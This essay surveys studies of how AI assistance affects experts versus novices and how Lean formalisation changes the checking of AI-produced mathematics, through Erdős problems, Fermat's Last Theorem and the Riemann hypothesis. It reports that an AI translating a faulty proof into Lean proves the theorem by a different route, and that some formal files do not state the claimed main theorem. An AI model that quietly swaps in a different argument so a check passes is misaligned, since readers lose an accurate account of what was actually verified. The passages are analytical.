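Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment in Argentina between September and November 2025 with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, worked through several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group. AI raised the scores of the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and those of the better educated by 0.834, which cut the gap to 0.139.

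Participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI, and a gap of 0.200 reappeared between the two groups that had used it. People who had relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even if they put in little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also put in effort. So part of what AI gave people was a good answer that they could not have defended very well.

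Doctors with different levels of experience also perform more alike when they use a good model. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support raised the share of correct decisions about stroke treatment from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists did not improve significantly, probably because they had little room to. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases, and the differences between the levels disappeared after the doctors saw a model's suggestions. With only seven doctors at each level, the study could easily have missed a remaining difference.

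Results across medical AI are more mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found nine in which experts and non-experts gained about equally, six in which non-experts gained more, and two in which experts gained more.

The levelling disappears when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures from the 2023 mammogram study that Sutter cites, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. On those 12, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

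We can use these figures to estimate how the value of experience depends on the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, as it was for those 40 mammograms, inexperienced readers would be right about 62% of the time and very experienced readers about 71%. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, they would be right about 77% and 80% of the time. So most of the experts' advantage disappears as the AI improves, assuming people don't trust it more as a result, though Feigh's work on vigilance suggests they would.

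Experts also sometimes reject good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared the teaching decisions of experienced tutors with those of people who had never tutored. The tutors were better at rejecting the AI's wrong suggestions, but they sometimes overruled it when it was right. The novices trusted it more and were more accurate overall as a result.

This mistake does more harm as models improve. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that advanced models now match or exceed trained physicians on board examinations in kidney medicine. If a model is right more often than a doctor, the doctor will do worse by overruling it at every disagreement than by accepting every answer unread. But the examinations are multiple-choice, and evidence that AI makes doctors more accurate in realistic settings is still limited and mixed.

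Another study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), measures the two mistakes separately. It reports that doctors whose own answer was wrong adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and that doctors whose own answer was right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. When the advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, against 34% without one, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, against 92% without one. Many doctors seem to have taken the citation as a reason not to check the advice, although citations are supposed to make checking easier.

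*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared coding agents with chatbots in an experiment with 59 computer science students. With an agent, students' earlier skill made less difference to the first program they produced. But agent users understood their code less well, which made it harder for them to extend. Anyone who measured only the first program would have concluded that agents put beginners on a level with better programmers.

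How close a user's own job is to the task also matters. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a large British firm, which Fortune (2026) identifies as IG. The firm's usual article writers, colleagues in a neighbouring occupation and colleagues in a distant one each planned and then wrote an article. AI did more to close the gap with the usual writers for the neighbouring group than for the distant one, and more for planning than for writing. One plausible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that an outsider can judge whether an outline is sensible but not whether every sentence of a specialist article is right.

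Skill at checking may also be separate from knowledge of the subject. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 students at Texas A&M University spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. ChatGPT helped on average, but neither students' grades nor their prior knowledge predicted who gained. Their ability to prompt a model well and to filter and verify its answers did predict it, and students who were weak at this gained little or even did worse. This supports the view that checking matters, but students rated that ability themselves in a survey before the experiment. The measure also combines prompting with checking, so the result can't show which of them explains the gains.

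### Whether cheap errors explain the difference

Errors had minor consequences in nearly all of these experiments, so the stakes can't explain most of the differences between them. The Argentine participants stood to lose part of a gift card worth about $18. The radiologists were reading test images, so no patient was harmed when they were misled. Yet AI narrowed the gap between groups in the Argentine experiment and widened it in the radiology one. The two experiments differed in how often the AI was wrong and how many of its errors each group could catch.

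The exception is an experiment with real businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an adviser based on GPT-4 and followed them for five months. They found no clear effect on average. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, and those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which advice they chose to follow. Mistakes cost the owners money and took time to show, and nobody could look up the right answer. This fits the idea that people with good judgement gain more when errors are expensive, but it is a single experiment with an old model.

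A milder version of the same pattern may exist in accounting. The researchers Choi and Xie, quoted in CFO Dive, suggest that less experienced accountants may gain less from AI because they rely on it even when its confidence is low. A confidence score gives users a quick hint about where to look, but it helps only if they act on it.

The consequences of errors matter most when people apply these results outside the experiments. Test scores give every mistake equal weight. Raising the share of correct stroke decisions by non-specialists from 60% to 85% is a large improvement, and it could save lives in a hospital with no specialist on duty. Where a specialist is available, the remaining 15% error rate is a good reason to call one.

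Someone else can also check the output before a novice sees it. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, call the expertise needed to screen AI output the "judgement burden", and argue that AI widens gaps when weaker users have to do the screening themselves. They studied a first-year economics course at a British university. For one half of the course, students received podcasts, lists of questions and study guides that AI had produced from the course documents and a named tutor had checked and corrected. The other half had no similar materials, and neither half had them the previous year.

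Marks in the half with the new materials were 2.34 points higher, out of 50, than the comparison would predict. About three-quarters of the gain came from the bottom fifth of marks, and the share of marks below 60% fell by 24.7 percentage points. Sharing a check also changes the calculation in the break-even rule. If the tutor spends 20 hours on the materials, that is about 14 minutes for each of the 85 students. Many of them could not have done the check themselves, however long they had.

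The study was small and not randomised, and students may have moved revision time from one half of the course to the other. The average gain also weakens when Dang and Nguyen leave out the lowest marks from the earlier year, although the fall in marks below 60% does not. No group received the same materials unchecked, and extra study materials might help weaker students whoever made them, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the tutor's checking.

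## What machine-checked proof takes over from expert mathematicians

### Grading 200 answers by hand

Expert users seldom count a model's failures, but Google DeepMind did so in December 2025. It spent eight days running Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team could not feasibly have graded an answer to every problem. Aletheia therefore uses a language model to check each proof for mistakes before a person sees it, and 212 answers remained after this check.

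Mathematicians then went through the 212. Most of these readers were not specialists in the problem at hand, and they worked quickly, cutting the pile to 27 candidates. Specialists studied those with care and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. The other 200 came out like this:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
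|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not an answer to the question intended | 50 | 25% |
| Valid, and an answer to the question intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Eight of the 13 solutions were already in the literature. Aletheia found five of them there and rediscovered the other three. The remaining five seemed to be new, but the team's experts thought none worth a research paper by itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia looked up, and nobody has established that all 700 problems were really open.

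The 137 flawed answers show the limits of trusting one language model to check another, because all of them had passed Aletheia's own check. That check saved the team from reviewing 488 other answers, some of which may have been right, but passing it did not guarantee that an answer was correct.

Lean would have done much better at this part of the job. If Aletheia had needed to supply a Lean proof with each answer, the kernel should have rejected the 137 flawed ones, and the share of useful answers would have risen from 6.5% to 21% (13 out of 63). The 50 valid answers to the wrong question would still have passed. In most of these, Aletheia had interpreted a technical term differently from the database. In others, the database or Erdős had left something out of the problem, which made it too easy.

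Lean also can't check whether a result has already been published. Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant took them longer than any other step. While they did this, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five.

They published the whole count on Terence Tao's advice. They remark that people who say AI is accelerating science tend to present only the successes and leave out the time others spent checking wrong answers. Most of the testimonials in the argument from experts make the same omission.

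### One theorem, from idea to kernel

Mathematicians have had a strict definition of proof for about a century. In David Hilbert's version, a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) reports knowing of no mathematician who ever tried to publish in that style, and calls the profession's boast of absolute proof "a convenient lie". Writing out every step was too much work, but AI can now do most of it.

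Erdős problem 397 is small enough to follow all the way through. It concerns the numbers C(2n, n), which count the ways of choosing n things from 2n. The list begins 2, 6, 20, 70, 252, 924. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways to build two equal products out of different numbers from this list. Here is one way:

6 × 924 × C(98, 49) = 20 × 70 × C(100, 50)

The two large numbers have 29 or so digits, but C(100, 50) is exactly 3.96 times C(98, 49), so a pocket calculator is enough: 6 × 924 and 20 × 70 × 3.96 both equal 5,544. The same pattern works for every whole number a from 2 upwards, with c = 8a² + 8a + 1:

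C(2a, a) × C(4a+4, 2a+2) × C(2c, c) = C(2a+2, a+1) × C(4a, 2a) × C(2c+2, c+1)

The example above is the case a = 2. Since a can be arbitrarily large, there are infinitely many equal products, and the answer to the problem is no.

Aletheia found a simple counterexample during DeepMind's trial, and other people later got the same one from different systems. Their route to a formal proof went as follows:

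1. GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from OpenAI, produced the counterexample and an informal argument for it.
2. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned the argument into Lean code. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes this division of labour for several Erdős problems.
3. Lean's kernel checked every step.
4. People read the formal statement to see whether it matched the problem, and searched for earlier solutions.

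In the last step, problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 contest to select China's olympiad team, according to Feng and colleagues. The proof was valid, but the problem was less open than the database suggested.

OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it published solutions to ten problems of more interest to mathematicians. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's model found the arguments, people and the model together wrote them up as papers for others to read, and the model then formalised each one in Lean without human help. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the company's list prices.

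### Two very long proofs

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles submitted a proof in 1993 that contained an error. He repaired it with his former student Richard Taylor and published a version of about 129 pages in 1995. Verifying the proof took months of painstaking work, according to Bailey (2026) in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*.

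In September 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for AI formalisation, had given Claude the task, and Claude finished it in 11 days, working largely by itself. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to a later company account, dozens of agents worked on the proof.

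Anthropic then sent the code to Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who had £1 million and five years to formalise a proof of the theorem himself. His own computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard reports that the 13.4 million lines compiled, taking nearly 20 times as long as Lean's whole mathematics library. The code also passed comparator, a tool that checks that it proves the intended formal statement.

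Claude's argument works only when the exponent is a prime of at least 17. Four mathematicians had already formalised the theorem for a class of primes that includes every odd prime below 37, so the two proofs together cover every odd prime.

Buzzard thinks Anthropic's work adds essentially nothing to mathematics, since he was already 99.9% sure the proof was right. But he was impressed that AI could formalise thousands of pages of difficult literature from end to end. He expects this to make refereeing far less painful, and to expose papers that rest on results "known to the experts" which nobody has written down.

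The next large formalisation was of the classification theorem, which lists all the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the ones from which all other finite groups are built. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean version in October, which dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days under the direction of the company's engineers and mathematicians. The agents did not work alone, since Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The agents also began from a plan that the company had given them.

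The project found that a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification, was wrong. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, traces the error to a claim in a 1986 paper by John Walter. The claim fails for the group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements and is small by the standards of the subject. The article counts 34 major logical discrepancies in all.

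Software found a mistake in the proof that had stood in the literature for 40 years. The theorem itself is true, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Axiom's team repaired the proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the world's leading experts on finite groups, using a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976.

The speed of these projects is easier to appreciate next to earlier ones:

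| Formal proof | Who wrote it | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem, part of the classification | 15 people | 6 years | – |
| Kepler conjecture | A team of people | About 20 work-years | 500,000 |
| Feit–Thompson and three further theorems | AI, with a team at Tsinghua University | About 6 months | 994,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude, directed by one researcher | 11 days | 13.4 million |
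| The whole classification | AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff | 24 days | 43.1 million |

The first and third rows are the most directly comparable, because they include the same theorem. 韩 (2026) explains in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the Tsinghua system paused for human input whenever it met something doubtful. The system also found wrong signs and subscripts in the sources, errors that human readers tend to correct without noticing.

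The table shows elapsed time, not cost. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million. The line counts are also a poor measure of achievement, since AI tends to write formal proofs that are much longer than necessary. Hales cites a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, which shrank from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000 after pruning.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at formal proof, but they are "deeply concerned" by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

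### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 looks at first like a natural experiment on formal checking. An unreleased model had written 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. A specialist refereeing one manuscript a week would need about 14 years to check them all.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that none of the three had Lean code.

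The three withdrawals provide almost no statistical evidence that Lean checking made a difference. All three manuscripts were unchecked, but a single mistake led to all three withdrawals. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so one mistake occurring at random would probably have been among them even if Lean had no effect. The two groups may also have differed from the start, for instance if the easier results were formalised first.

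How Lean works is a much better reason to trust the checked group. If someone uses `ring` to try to prove that (a + b)(a − b) = a² + b², it fails, and so does a long argument with a wrong sign in the middle. An error also can't spread unnoticed from one paper to the next. A Lean proof that relies on an earlier result has to cite a theorem that the kernel has accepted, so the two dependent manuscripts would have failed along with the first. OpenAI drew the same distinction in a warning quoted by *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

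No further withdrawals had followed by 12 November, but this is only mildly reassuring about the manuscripts without code, since few people can read them and fewer have the time. Nobody had systematically tested the manuscripts with code either. Buzzard had no reason to think such tests would fail, but he had found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem.

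OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard thinks the company published with some of the formalisations unfinished. One paper, for example, is supposed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960. The accompanying code doesn't prove the conjecture, though it does prove Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers an impressive result. For about one theorem in eight, then, readers still have to check the main argument themselves or find someone who can, much as they would without the code.

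### How reliable Lean is

Hales begins with Lean's logic. Ordinary mathematics rests on set theory, whereas Lean uses type theory, in which a paradoxical object such as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves is a grammatical error. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner, who showed how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in the extended set theory, so mathematicians who are comfortable with the extended set theory have little reason to worry about that version of type theory.

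The program that applies this logic is a more likely source of error. Running a second checker helps because a faulty proof would then have to exploit a bug in both, although the bugs of September 2026 showed that this can happen. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that users can export proofs and check them with other software. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark for such software, has existed since 2026.

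A bug in a kernel is also much easier to recover from than a referee's lapse. Once the developers fix it, anyone can recheck the old proofs with the corrected kernel, and a proof that still passes did not depend on the bug. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this takes a large computer and some time. Nobody could ask a hundred mathematicians to referee 15,000 pages again because one of them had been careless.

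Checking a Lean proof starts with a search for shortcuts in the code, which takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the mathematics. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and then accepts everything built on it, with a warning. An author can also add an axiom, or use `native_decide`, which hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler, a far larger program than the kernel. All of these have legitimate uses while a proof is being written. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a review of OpenAI's August release by the software company noze, found none of them in the ten main files, which declared only Lean's three standard axioms.

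### Whose expertise a valid proof needs

With a Lean proof and a formal statement that he could read, Gowers would have needed only a computer, not Rajagopal, to check whether ChatGPT's second result was correct. A Lean version would also have settled the experts' disagreement over one First Proof answer.

The skill of the person who prompts the model also matters less. Peng specialises in tools for formalisation, and the validity of Claude's proof does not depend on how much number theory he knows. Even Buzzard, who knows a great deal, vouched for the proof by compiling the code and running comparator rather than by reading it. A competent programmer with the same machine could have done this.

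Mathematicians have begun to use Lean on their own work in this way. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using AI to verify research papers in Lean, and links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. Buzzard, introducing the post, writes that he would probably not have believed it in 2024. Lean also lets mathematicians rely on people whose reputations they don't know. De Moura tells the Simons Foundation that mathematicians most love being able to work with people they have never met.

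Once a machine has checked a proof, the user's expertise and an eminent mathematician's word matter much less to the narrow question of whether the proof is valid. This applies only where a formal proof exists, and more than half of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had none.

A machine check also applies only to the statement that the machine checked, and somebody still has to read that statement. Reading it is usually far less work than reading the proof. In the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, while the whole project has 43.1 million lines of code. But in November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups in the classification.

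## What a checked proof still leaves to experts

### Validity, fidelity and significance

A referee who works through a proof line by line also checks the theorem's statement, almost by accident. Following the steps requires understanding the objects involved, and a reader who understands them will probably notice if the theorem says something odd. Lean removes the need to read the steps, so somebody now has to check the statement separately.

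Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, make this point by splitting verification into three layers:

- Validity: does every step follow from the axioms and from earlier steps?
- Fidelity: does the formal statement, with every definition behind it, mean what mathematicians mean by the question?
- Significance: is the result new, and does it matter?

Lean's kernel establishes that a proof is valid, but people still have to read the formal statement to check its fidelity to the intended result. To gauge how much work this takes, Kallel and El Louadi measured the files for the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, about 379 times as much as the 55.6 kilobytes of statements that people have to read. At 1,000 characters a minute, reading the proofs would take 45 eight-hour days, and reading the statements would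 take about an hour.

Checking a statement takes much longer than reading it. The twelve statement files contain 38 theorems and 218 definitions that OpenAI's model wrote. Each file loads mathlib but defines its central concepts afresh. One result is that a problem about grids of points is hard to solve even approximately, and its file has its own definitions of Turing machines and the class NP. If that definition of NP were wrong, the theorem would still be valid but would not be about NP. At 15 minutes per definition, specialists in several fields would need about seven working days in total to compare all 218 with their usual meanings. The work is also uneven, since one file has 60 definitions and two have only three each.

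OpenAI's records list the files as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that a person may have read the statements without recording it, but nobody outside the company can rely on that.

One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says roughly that a certain kind of infinite group can be recovered from an algebra built out of it. The formal statement is 223 lines long. Within a day, someone posted a critique claiming that OpenAI's groups failed one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other people found an apparent error in it. It also looked machine-written. Four weeks later the dispute was still going, and some people had decided who was right by asking language models.

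Kallel and El Louadi blame the shortage of people who know both von Neumann algebras and Lean. That is fair, but their own distinction resolves more of the dispute than they allow. By their account, the formal statement includes the disputed condition with its standard definition, so the kernel has checked that the groups satisfy it, regardless of the critique of particular lemmas. A specialist still has to decide whether the other definitions match the usual ones. For example, the file defines one property using only representations up to a certain size, and that restriction may or may not matter.

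### A valid theorem about nothing

Here is a small failure of fidelity, condensed from an example by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Suppose a textbook says: "Let n be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1." The natural numbers here include 0. An AI might translate this as:

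```
noncomputable def n : ℕ := sInf {k : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ k}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n + 1)
theorem square_of_r : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

Lean accepts this, but the n that the textbook describes does not exist, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. The function `sInf` returns the smallest number in a set, or 0 if the set is empty, so Lean sets n to 0 and r to 1 without a warning. One could then prove `n = 0`, which a trusting reader would take to mean that 0 is not the sum of two natural numbers, even though 0 = 0 + 0.

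Lean uses default values by design, because they spare users many side conditions. A careful translator can instead use `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that a suitable number exists before it returns the smallest one. The kernel can't check which of the two the textbook needed.

Careful people make mistakes of this kind too. In the project to formalise the Kepler conjecture, Hales showed that the density of a sphere packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where π/√18 is about 0.74. According to Kallel and El Louadi, N. Scharf noticed in 2017 that c depends on the packing, although the intended statement needs a single c for all packings. If c were a million for some packing, the bound would exceed 1, and so be useless, for every ball with a radius below about 3.9 million. The error doesn't threaten the conjecture, because in both versions the bound approaches π/√18 for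 every packing as the ball grows. But it would matter to someone who needed a bound for a ball of a particular size.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

An AI asked to formalise a proof can also prove the same theorem with a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, while the original expression is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof, which shows that the theorem is true even though the written proof is still wrong.

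This happens because the AI's goal is to produce a proof that Lean accepts. If the written argument has a gap, bypassing the gap is the quickest way to do that.

Bastounis and colleagues looked for similar changes in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of these equations can "blow up" in finite time, and published a written paper and a Lean proof. At one point the paper solves a simpler equation and controls the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The Lean proof needs m + 5 because it sums a different infinite series. It also replaces the paper's bound on a pressure term with a different bound, derived in a different way.

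Lean has checked the formal theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that it is correct. The input in the first example has derivatives of every order, so using its fifth derivative causes no problem.

The Lean proof doesn't verify the written argument. A mathematician who wanted to reuse the four-derivative bound couldn't cite the Lean code for it and would have to check that part of the paper by hand. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the bound is false. The difference between the Lean proof and the written one matters most to people who read the paper to learn how the proof works, since no machine has checked the argument they are reading.

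They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. The argument generalises the textbook example by replacing "x + y = n" with any polynomial equation that involves n and several other unknowns, where n is defined as the smallest number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. A faithful translator has to determine whether such an n exists. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem had already shown that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether such an n exists is harder still, because even a machine that could tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop couldn't do it in every case.

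This result rules out a translator that handles every possible text without error, but not one that handles nearly all the theorems mathematicians care about. Similarly, no program can decide whether every other program stops, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. A translator can also decline a doubtful case or ask the author. The result is no reason to prefer human translators, since nobody has a method for deciding these equations either. Only counting their errors can show how often AI translators go wrong on real mathematics.

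### Whether a proof needs readers

DeMillo and Lipton argue that even a faithful translation would lack what makes a proof useful, which is that people absorb it and apply its techniques to other problems. A Lean certificate carries a single bit of information, verified or not, and they conclude that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all".

In the 1750s Leonhard Euler held that a solid's number of corners, minus its number of edges, plus its number of faces, is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a hundred more years of argument and counterexamples to work out which solids the formula applies to. A proof assistant could have checked the formula for any definition of a solid that Euler gave it, but it wouldn't have supplied the right definition.

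In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes the same thing from his own experience. The theorem he considers his second best took only a few pages to prove once he had found the right definitions. Finding those definitions was the hard part, and they later appeared in a 700-page book by other people.

DeMillo and Lipton push the argument too far when they predict that, for truly interesting theorems, disputes over definitions will never end and formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". Lean had already accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when their paper appeared in November 2026, and it accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same month.

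*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) judges the original 1979 paper more fairly, finding it right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. Kallel and El Louadi reply in much the same way. They think that proofs nobody reads don't create belief by themselves, but that mechanical checking works anyway.

Knowing only that a theorem is true can also be useful. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved a limit on how far the number of primes below x can stray from a standard estimate, provided that the Riemann hypothesis is true. As DeMillo and Lipton note, that condition made the theorem correct all along, but nobody could rely on the limit until somebody proved the hypothesis. Now people can use it without understanding the proof.

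DeMillo and Lipton propose a test in which an AI company chooses one theorem, submits an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and sends someone who can explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions from the floor. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so getting in would be easy. This is a sensible test of fidelity and of whether anyone has understood the proof, but it would be a poor test of validity, because an audience of mathematicians would judge that less reliably than Lean does.

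### Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true

Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 without a written version. He said in an accompanying note that a written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and would be an unreadable travesty. Three days later he admitted that the number was a joke, and the real draft is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He had expected mathematicians to see the humour, according to 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026).

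Fidelity was easy to establish in this case, because mathlib already had a formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a journal the year before, so nobody could have written it to suit Claude's proof. Slightly tidied, it reads:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
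```

In words, the real part of s is ½ wherever the zeta function equals zero, except at s = −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there and Lean supplies a default, as it did for the smallest member of an empty set.

Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. OpenAI's Connes result also had a valid proof, but it came with 22 new definitions and was still in dispute after four weeks. Part of the difference is that far more people wanted to check the Riemann hypothesis, but they also had much less to dispute because its statement was already in mathlib.

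The Lean code could not differ from a written proof either, because the release did not include one, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but hardly any of them could say why. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, calculates that just reading the code would take one person more than 13 working years. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objects that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The objection about certainty is weak, because no mathematician could be fully certain of the original proof of the classification theorem either, and the Riemann proof has been checked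 more thoroughly. The objection about understanding is right for now, and Alpöge, who wrote that he couldn't produce anything readable, doesn't dispute it.

Something is known about how the proof works, which gives number theorists somewhere to start. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that the proof descends from an argument by Stepanov, which settles an analogous problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Alpöge also names the tool that Claude used to carry the idea over, and expects other people to simplify the proof massively.

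A year before the release, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be a proof, because proofs are supposed to produce understanding. Cutts answers that anyone who accepts Lean to verify proofs has to accept this one. They partly disagree about what the word "proof" means. The result can be used today by someone who only needs the hypothesis to be true, but anyone hoping to use the proof's methods on another problem has to wait until somebody explains them.

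Experts can sometimes distil a proof quickly. On the day in May 2026 that OpenAI announced a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, five mathematicians published a short, readable version. They traced its main ideas to earlier work, and one of them soon improved the result by supplying an explicit constant. But that was a single construction, and Scott Aaronson expects the Riemann proof to take years to distil.

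Explaining a checked proof may take longer if nobody gets credit for it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that Lean has become a kind of time-stamp, which lets people claim a theorem before they write it up in a way others can follow. Bessis announced his best theorem at the bottom of a conference slide and never wrote it down. He now thinks that claiming it removed other people's incentive to do so.

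A readable proof can be less reliable than a machine-checked one. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Within about eight hours, several people using AI models had reported problems with it. A number theorist may still learn more from Masullo's draft than from 17 million lines of Lean, but wouldn't yet want to build on the draft's conclusion.

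### Trusting Lean

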